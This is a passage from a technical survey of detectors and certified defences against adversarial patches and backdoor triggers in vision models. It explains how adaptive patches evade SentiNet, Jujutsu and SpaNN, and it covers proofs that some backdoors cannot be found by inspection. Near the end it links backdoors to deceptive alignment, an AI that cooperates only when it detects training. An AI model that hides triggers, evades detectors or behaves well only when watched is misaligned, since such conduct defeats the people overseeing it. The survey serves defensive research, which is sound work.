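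Chen and colleagues recommend that Jujutsu repair 75% or all of the box. Patches made to survive a 75% repair almost never worked. Patches made to survive a 50% repair, however, still succeeded 22% of the time when Jujutsu repaired the whole box. A full repair should remove the patch completely, so most of these successes probably came from images that Jujutsu never flagged.

The ImageNet results support this explanation. The adaptive patch fooled the undefended classifier on 76.8% of images, and 23.5% of its attacks went undetected. For the ordinary patch, the figures were 99% and about 0.3%. A patch that sometimes fails will also fail on some of the held-out images, and one such failure is enough to prevent an alarm. If the 23.5% refers to successful attacks, about 18% of all attempts fooled the classifier without being detected.

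The patch lost less than a quarter of its effectiveness, but the share of attacks that Jujutsu missed rose about 90-fold. This is a much better result for the attacker than the trade-off between influence and concealment suggests. Jujutsu keeps its false alarms low by requiring a match on both held-out images, but this rule also makes it vulnerable to moderately strong patches.

### Adaptive attacks on statistical detectors

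Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN, which looks for unusual clusters of activations, on photographs of people from the INRIA dataset. They made five patches at each of seven levels of stealth, with no attempt to evade SpaNN at the lowest level. As stealth increased, the patches' effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The researchers conclude that SpaNN is robust to an adaptive attacker.

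The evaluation of SpaNN reports effectiveness and detection separately, but a defender also needs to know how often a patch works without being detected. Suppose a patch works on 20% of images and SpaNN detects it on 60%. The patch could then work undetected on anywhere from 0% to 20% of images, depending on whether SpaNN misses the effective patches or the harmless ones. The test used only one object detector, one dataset and one patch per person, so it provides little evidence about adaptive attacks on classifiers or attacks with several patches.

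The patches made to evade SpaNN also lowered the detection rates of other methods. The detection rates of Jedi and Themis fell more than their developers had reported under adaptive attacks. NAPGuard was almost unaffected until the highest level of stealth, where its detection rate fell more than SpaNN's. A patch tuned against one detector can therefore evade others, which is a reason to be cautious about treating detectors' errors as independent when combining them.

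Some of the lost detections are harmless, however. Jedi and Themis check whether covering a suspicious area changes the output, so they usually can't detect a patch that no longer hides anyone. When making the patches stealthier also makes them less effective, the two methods' detection rates fall even if no more attacks succeed.

This may explain why Zheng and colleagues judged Jedi more favourably in their benchmark of defences for object detectors. They measured how well the detector still found people, and a patch that has become harmless does not lower that score. They consider Jedi and Z-Mask relatively robust because an attacker who suppresses high entropy or strong activations also weakens the patch.

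Among the defences that detect or segment patches, only PAD was largely unaffected by adaptive attacks, while SAC was easy to bypass. PAD looks for regions that don't match their surroundings and refines them with the large segmentation model Segment Anything. Zheng and colleagues think this combination makes it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes to a patch would help. DIFFender lost less performance than NutNet, and they give a similar explanation, that its diffusion model works partly at random.

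These explanations for PAD and DIFFender are less reassuring than the one for Jedi, because they suggest that an evasive patch is hard to find, but not that it would be weak or that none exists. A better search method could still find one.

Performance against ordinary attacks was also a poor predictor of performance against adaptive ones. Of the nine defences in the main comparison, NutNet had the highest average precision and DIFFender the lowest, but DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better. That doesn't make DIFFender the better choice, because its average precision against ordinary attacks was about 20 percentage points lower.

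### Size and shape

Chou and colleagues found that SentiNet can miss partly transparent patches that cover more than about 35% of the image. In the test with the inert pattern, such an attack resembles a large natural object. Moving the decision boundary would catch more of these attacks but also flag more ordinary photographs of large objects, so the limit is hard to remove.

The limit applies to the share of the picture that the object fills, not its physical size. In an image 224 pixels wide, a square covering 35% of the area is about 133 pixels wide. A sticker would have to be very large to fill that much of a street scene, but a much smaller one could fill the same share of an image cropped to a single traffic sign.

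SentiNet also missed many small patches in the tests by Chen and colleagues. It may therefore work best on medium-sized patches, although the results for small and large patches come from different networks.

Zheng and colleagues found that defences for object detectors located larger patches more accurately, but that the object detector then found fewer people. Larger patches are probably stronger attacks, and painting over one also hides more of the person wearing it. Irregularly shaped patches also caused problems for defences that draw rectangles around patches or were trained on only a few shapes.

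### Attacks in several parts

SentiNet detected about 99% of attacks that used two toaster patches, but this is weak evidence that it can detect triggers whose parts work only together. Each toaster patch could probably fool the classifier alone, so SentiNet needed to find only one.

SentiNet might still detect such a trigger, because it pastes everything inside the mask at once and keeps the parts in their original positions. The mask would have to cover enough of every part. In the test with two patches, the mask covered substantial portions of both 97.4% of the time. If each patch had the same, independent chance of being covered, that chance was about 98.7%. At that rate, a mask would cover substantial portions of all ten parts of a trigger about 88% of the time.

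The real figure would probably be lower, because small parts are harder to locate on a coarse saliency map. The mask would also include some of the area around each part. As the mask grew, the inert pattern would hide more of the test images, and the attack would start to look like a large natural object.

Jujutsu is likely to do worse on triggers split into several parts. Its extended version looks for one patch at a time and stops when the region it finds has no effect on other images. If no part works alone, it would stop after finding the first part.

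Repairing an image can be easier than detecting the attack. A pasting test works only if it copies every necessary part of the trigger, whereas a repair should disable the trigger by removing any one of those parts. This may be why Februus, which repaints the most influential region of every image, almost completely disabled a trigger made of separate pieces.

An attacker can also use several patches that each work alone. With four of them, Themis did little better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect on most defences for object detectors. When they increased the number of patches from one to three, average precision with PAD, NAPGuard or NutNet fell by 4 to 5 percentage points on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, compared with 5 to 7 points without any defence. The defences removed three patches almost as well as one, so most of the decline may come from the stronger attack.

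### Triggers made for one image or spread across it

A pasting test relies on the attack object working on other images, so SentiNet missed almost all of the single-face attacks in the tests by Li and colleagues. Even a perfect saliency map would not help much, because the region it found would have little effect on other faces.

Some backdoors are designed to use a different trigger for each image. The trigger can depend on the image's content and may have no effect on another image. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that these attacks can have high success rates while evading STRIP and methods that try to reconstruct a single trigger from the model. STRIP is vulnerable because it blends the incoming image with others, and a trigger made for one image may not work after blending.

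Other triggers have no clear location. The survey describes faint patterns blended into the whole image, slight geometric distortions, reflections like those in a window, and changes spread across the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine detail). A saliency map of such an image may highlight the main object or some arbitrary area. Copying that area onto other images would transfer only part of the trigger, and the number of images that fool the model could look normal.

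Some detectors can catch spread-out triggers. STRIP detected one that covered the entire picture, but that trigger was the same for every image and strong enough to survive blending. Kou and colleagues' detector for screen-operating agents found 89.8% of attacks that used a faint full-screen pattern. Triggers that are both spread out and different for each image are probably the hardest for these detectors to catch.

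A backdoor trigger can also be a natural feature, such as glasses, the colour of someone's clothing or an object in the background. Abbasi and colleagues write that filtering inputs or removing patches often fails against these triggers because they look like part of a normal image. Their claim is probably too pessimistic for small objects that work as triggers on many images, since SentiNet detected 85% of attacks that used a flower on a stop sign. It is more convincing for clothing or a background, which may fill much of the picture and have no clear edge.

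According to Abbasi and colleagues, visually subtle triggers are often more fragile when the image undergoes strong physical changes or heavy processing. Attackers would also find it hard to produce a faint pixel distortion by placing an object in front of a camera. These triggers therefore probably threaten systems that accept uploaded files more than systems that control their own cameras.

### When the model's explanations are unreliable

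SentiNet and Jujutsu find the suspicious region using saliency maps computed from the protected model's gradients. If the model is untampered, an attacker can influence these maps only through the image. An attacker who controls training also influences the weights, which the gradients depend on, and so may be able to alter the maps as well as the model's predictions.

Chou and colleagues consider an attacker who controls training, but only when they discuss the inert pattern. Their experiments on the saliency map used an untampered network. Grad-CAM can find triggers in trojaned and poisoned networks, but the makers of the networks tested weren't trying to mislead it.

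Saliency maps can fail on a backdoored model even when the attack was not designed to fool them. Subramanya and colleagues tested an attack designed to hide the trigger from people inspecting the training data, and found that the most salient region in convolutional networks did not include the trigger. SentiNet missed more than a third of triggered inputs in some 2023 tests on models adapted to new tasks with a visual prompt, which is a learned pattern of pixels added to each input.

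A defender could choose the saliency method after receiving the model, just as SentiNet's user can choose the inert pattern. This would make it harder for an attacker to prepare for a particular method, but it may not help much because different methods can share the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found that six of the seven methods they tested on backdoored ImageNet models failed to cover the whole trigger.

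Checking the explanations before deployment is not enough either, because an attacker may change the model later. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that alter a deployed model's weights in memory, in one case by changing a single bit. A detector that runs on each input at least tests the altered model.

A detector can check a saliency map by covering the highlighted region and classifying the image again. If the attacker's label remains, the map left out at least part of what caused that label. But a clean photograph of a cat may also keep its label when one ear is covered, so the detector can't use an unchanged label to tell a misleading map from a clean image.

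## What can be proved about detecting unknown attacks

Experiments with adaptive attacks cannot rule out that a more skilful attacker would do better. Certified detection comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. For patches, the proof usually relies on sliding a mask across the image.

### Masks that always cover the patch

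Suppose an image is a grid of 4 × 4 cells and the attacker can change any square of up to 2 × 2 cells. The defender uses four masks of 3 × 3 cells, one in each corner. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers all of it.

Suppose a network labels a clean photograph of a stop sign "stop" under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch in the top-right corner that makes the network return "speed limit".

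| Mask | Clean photograph | Photograph with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | stop | speed limit |
| Top left | stop | speed limit |
| Top right | stop | stop |
| Bottom left | stop | speed limit |
| Bottom right | stop | speed limit |

The top-right mask hides the whole patch, so the network receives the same pixels as it would from the clean photograph with the same mask, and it must return "stop". The attacker may control the other four predictions, but not this one. If all five agree, they are all "stop" and the attack has failed. If the attack changes the unmasked prediction, the predictions disagree and the detector raises an alarm.

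In symbols, let m be the area of the patch and w a mask that covers it, with 1 in the hidden cells. The clean image x and the attacked image x' differ only inside m, so

(1 − w)x' = (1 − w)x, and therefore f((1 − w)x') = f((1 − w)x) = y.

The defender can use many small masks or a few large ones. If the patch is at most p cells wide and the mask moves in steps of s cells, the mask has to be p + s − 1 cells wide. On the small grid, a one-cell step requires nine masks that each hide a quarter of the image, while a two-cell step requires four that each hide more than half. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends this kind of defence to classifiers that return several labels, treats the number of masks as a computational budget.

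### Conditions of the proof

The detector doesn't need to know the patch's pattern, position or target label, but the defender has to set the maximum patch size in advance. If no mask fully covers the patch, the attacker might control all the predictions and make them agree. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, point out that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker of unknown and unlimited ability.

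The number of patches also matters, since a mask that covers one patch may leave another visible.

The remaining condition is that the network labels the clean image correctly under every mask. Suppose the top-right mask hides so much of the stop sign that the network labels the clean photograph "speed limit". The detector then raises a false alarm. It can also miss an attack on the same photograph, because a patch in that corner could force the other four predictions to "speed limit", and all five would then agree.

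Certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that meet this last condition. It is a guaranteed minimum, and the detector may also catch attacks on other images. But it describes the test set, not an incoming image. If all the predictions for an incoming image are "speed limit", the image may show a real speed-limit sign, or it may be the result of a successful attack on an image that the defender could not have certified. *MRCert* (2026) presents what its developers call the first masking defence that certifies the recovered label for an image that already contains a patch.

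### Certified detection in practice

Running a network once for every mask can take a lot of computation. A 32 × 32 pixel mask moved one pixel at a time across a 224 × 224 pixel image has 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) avoids this by masking the network's feature map, so the part of the network that takes the most computation runs only once.

This works only if a patch affects a small part of the feature map. They therefore use BagNet-33, a network in which each cell of the map depends on a square of just 33 × 33 pixels. The mask has to be

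⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

cells wide, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the square that influences a cell, s the distance between neighbouring squares, and the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the mask is 8 cells wide. In most modern networks, a patch can influence the entire map, and no small mask would remove its effect.

PatchGuard++ raises an alarm if a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and has confidence above a threshold τ. Ignoring lower-confidence predictions reduces false alarms, but an image can be certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above τ. The table gives results for ImageNet with one square patch covering 2% of the image.

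| Threshold τ | Clean images labelled correctly, with no alarm | Images with certified detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.7 | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| 0.6 | 62.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| 0.3 | 56.1% | 45.4% |

The network is the same in every row, so the fall in the middle column comes from false alarms on photographs that it labels correctly. At τ = 0.3, the false alarm rate is at least 62.9 − 56.1 = 6.8%. That is higher than SentiNet's and Jujutsu's rates on ImageNet, though neither detector has a proof.

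Certified rates are much higher on easier tasks. At τ = 0.5, PatchGuard++ certified 76.3% of CIFAR-10 images, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and 92.9% of ImageNette images (the figure in the results table; the text has 92.2%). ImageNette has only ten classes, so hiding part of a picture is less likely to change the predicted label. Minority Reports, an earlier method that masks pixels, achieved similar results on CIFAR-10 but needed about 100 times as much computation.

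Vision transformers suit this approach because they already divide an image into squares and can leave some out. *PatchCensor* (2021) used them for certified detection by exhaustive testing. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie improved on earlier certified detection rates on ImageNet by up to about 16%, and they write that this largely closes the gap between certified detection and accuracy on clean images. They started from a masked autoencoder, a transformer that has learned to reconstruct pictures with most of the squares missing, which probably makes its predictions more stable under masks. They did not train it on patches.

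A typical transformer divides an image 224 pixels wide into 14 × 14 squares. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 3 × 3 of them, so the network has to run 144 times, each time with a different 3 × 3 block removed. Removing full-height strips three squares wide takes only 12 runs, but each run hides 21% of the image instead of about 5%.

ViP can also certify detection of two patches. It treats opposite edges of the image as joined, so a window of 10 × 10 squares can cover any two patches of this size, however far apart they are. Each window hides 51% of the image, and the network has to return the same label for all 196 window positions. This requirement is much harder to meet than the one for a single patch, so fewer images are likely to qualify.

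ViP raises an alarm whenever its predictions under different masks disagree. Every clean image it fails to certify therefore either causes a false alarm or gets the same wrong label under every mask. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) criticises certified detectors for relying on their fallback too often. When attacks are rare, a car that returns control to its driver at every alarm would do so mostly for clean images.

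### Certified recovery

Certified recovery guarantees the correct output despite the patch, so the system doesn't need a fallback, but it is usually harder to achieve than certified detection. PatchGuard, which PatchGuard++ extends, certified recovery for 26.0% of ImageNet images with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. At a similar clean accuracy, PatchGuard++ certified detection for 45.4%.

ViP certifies recovery with a vote. The network labels many narrow strips of the image separately, and a patch can change only the votes of strips it touches. If it touches at most M strips, it cannot change the winning label when that label leads by more than 2M votes, because each changed strip can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. For example, suppose 224 strips, each 19 pixels wide, start one pixel apart. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 50 of them. If "stop" has 170 votes and "speed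 limit" has 40, the patch can at most narrow the result to 120 to 90.

PatchCleanser instead covers the image with pairs of masks and certifies recovery if every pair gives the correct label. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, with a standard ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of German road sign images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the network to handle masks raised the rate to 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The method ran the network 666 times per image, which matches the count for 36 single masks plus all their pairs.

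Without the special training, PatchCleanser slightly reduced ResNet-50's accuracy under a real adversarial patch, from 76.6% with no defence to 74.6%. The specially trained version reached 85.7%. That patch targeted the undefended network, so the 60.0% figure is a better guide to performance against an informed attacker. The gain also required retraining, so a defender who has to use a finished model as it is can't get it.

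ObjectSeeker offers object detectors certified recovery against patches meant to hide objects. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, masking a different side each time. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, at least one run excludes it, and the detector may still find the object in that run.

ObjectSeeker then combines the boxes from all the runs. It discards a box from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than a fraction τ of it, and merges similar boxes among the rest. An attacker could try to exploit this step by making the detector produce misleading boxes. Xiang and colleagues prove that this can't remove a good enough box. If b is a box from a run without the patch and g is the true box, the final output always contains a box with the correct label that covers more than a fraction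 T of g, provided that

(τ·|b| − |b outside g|) / |g| > T

where the vertical bars mean area. With τ = 0.8, a true box of area 100, and a box b of area 60 that lies entirely inside it, the left side is 0.48. The guarantee therefore holds for any T below 0.48. If 10 of the 60 units lay outside the true box, the limit would fall to 0.38.

ObjectSeeker doesn't need the patch's size or shape to run, but proving that a particular object is protected requires a stated set of possible patches. Its predecessor, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 30% of objects in the VOC photo collection and 10% in COCO, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report rates two to six times as high for ObjectSeeker, with a performance loss of about 1% on clean images. The guarantee is only that the detector won't miss a certified object. It doesn't ensure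 that an attack will raise an alarm or prevent the detector from reporting objects that aren't there.

### Backdoored models

The masking proof requires only that the network returns the same label for the same pixels and that one mask hides everything the attacker changed. Why the network responds to the patch doesn't matter. A poisoned or trojaned network can meet both conditions, so the proof should also cover small backdoor triggers. This is an inference, because Xiang and Mittal, and Li, Zhang and Xie, state their results for adversarial patches.

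The proof also holds for an attack that works on only one image. Eyeglass frames made for a single face can evade a test that pastes the suspect region onto other images, but certified detection covers the frames if one mask can hide them. The proof doesn't cover triggers spread across the whole picture.

An attacker who controls training might train the network to respond to the mask itself. That would change the predicted labels of masked clean images, and the defender would see the effect when measuring certified accuracy before deployment. The defender needs to measure it on the network to be deployed, because the certified accuracy of a network without a backdoor doesn't show how stable a backdoored one is.

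### Strong detection implies strong classification

Suppose a detector accepts a clean image and labels it correctly, and for every altered version within a distance ε, it either returns the correct label or rejects the image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every version within ε/2.

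The classifier works in two steps.

1. It runs the detector on the incoming image and returns the label if the detector accepts it.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

As an example, suppose images are points on a line, with the clean image at 0 and ε = 8. An attacker moves the image to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 and will find an accepted point, because the detector accepts the clean image at 0. Any accepted point in this range is within 8 of the clean image, so its label must be correct.

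Such a search is far too slow for real images, so the classifier is not a practical defence. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. This gives us reason to doubt any detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one.

He examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied implausibly good classifiers. One detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9 would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best classifier at the time achieved 30%. Most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they applied to all attacks. Results for certified methods, which come with proofs, matched the theorem closely. A certified detector achieved 37% at one distance, and a certified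 classifier achieved 39% at half that distance.

Tramèr, who co-wrote *SentiNet*, points out that the theorem doesn't apply to patches. It requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps of length ε/2 never lead further than ε. Patch size isn't such a measure, because adding two small patches in opposite corners produces an image that no single patch of twice the size could produce.

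The same argument seems to work if the defender counts patches instead of measuring them. If a detector handles any two patches of a given size, searching over every way of replacing one patch-sized region should recover the correct label of an image that contains one patch. Detecting two patches should therefore be at least as hard as recovering from one, apart from computing time. This result is not in Tramèr's paper, but it suggests that claims of very strong multi-patch detection deserve the same suspicion.

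### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspection

The limits on model inspection are more severe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) claims that two kinds of backdoor are undetectable. Both depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

The first result concerns a defender who can only send inputs to a model and observe the outputs. A malicious trainer can backdoor any model so that this defender has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The second result concerns a defender who has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers only specific algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only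 with its random choices, yet no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

In both cases the attacker can activate the backdoor by slightly altering any input. The defender has to judge the model without seeing a triggered input, whereas a run-time detector receives the triggered image, so the result doesn't rule out SentiNet or certified masking. It is a good reason not to rely on inspecting the model alone. But it doesn't prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary convolutional network from someone who has its weights, because the second construction covers only certain learning algorithms.

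### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies detection at run time because of this limit on inspection. It defines detection as a game about functions that return 0 or 1, all from a known class F.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks one input x* from the distribution as the trigger.
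3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on other inputs. F is defendable if the defender has a strategy for winning with high probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

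The trigger has to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could start with a function that already had an odd exception and remove it, and the defender couldn't tell which of the two functions was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, functions that return 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. In a very flexible class, an attacker can change the label of one input without changing the labels of the others.

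Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The defender wins by relearning the function. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, uses them to predict the label of the input in question, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the function's answer, the defender reports a trigger. This works because the samples are small enough that most contain no input whose label the backdoor changed.

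With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. The proof bounds the chance of losing at roughly 3d divided by the sample size, or 0.15%. With ε = one in a thousand, each sample has only about 200 inputs, and the bound is useless because it rises to roughly 150%.

That strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with realistic computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in F accurately from examples, then an efficient defence exists. An efficient defence may exist even without such an algorithm, because defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf with the label. For inputs chosen uniformly at random, the defender can check how many tests the tree applied. A leaf reached after 20 tests receives about one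 input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs end up that deep, so an input that reaches a very deep leaf is suspicious.

No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites a program so that its behaviour stays the same but no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker could use the obfuscator to hide a circuit's exception for the trigger.

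This theory is closer to the task of a run-time detector than the other two results, but it doesn't settle whether small visible triggers can be detected. Its trigger is a single input that looks like any other, whereas a sticker stands out and works on many images. The theory doesn't apply to adversarial patches, because it requires a modified function. The positive result would probably require an extremely small ε for large neural networks, because they are very flexible. The negative result shows that no efficient method catches every possible backdoor. Certified masking avoids this limit by covering only triggers that fit under a mask.

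Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would cooperate when it detects signs of training and stop when they are absent. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since such a system would not have to use a randomly chosen trigger. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but say few examples exist.

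### What poisoning alone can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison training labels is less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko considers the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and asks whether an attacker could install one that no efficient defender could reconstruct.

The proof is that any procedure that installs the rule in a model by training on labelled examples has learned the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

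The result assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, has full access to the model and has labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs from the same distribution the attacker used. It doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues, or who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It should cover a simple poisoning attack such as the flower on a stop sign, but the defender would first need many pictures of signs with the flower, and a detector for unknown attacks has to work before anyone has collected such pictures.
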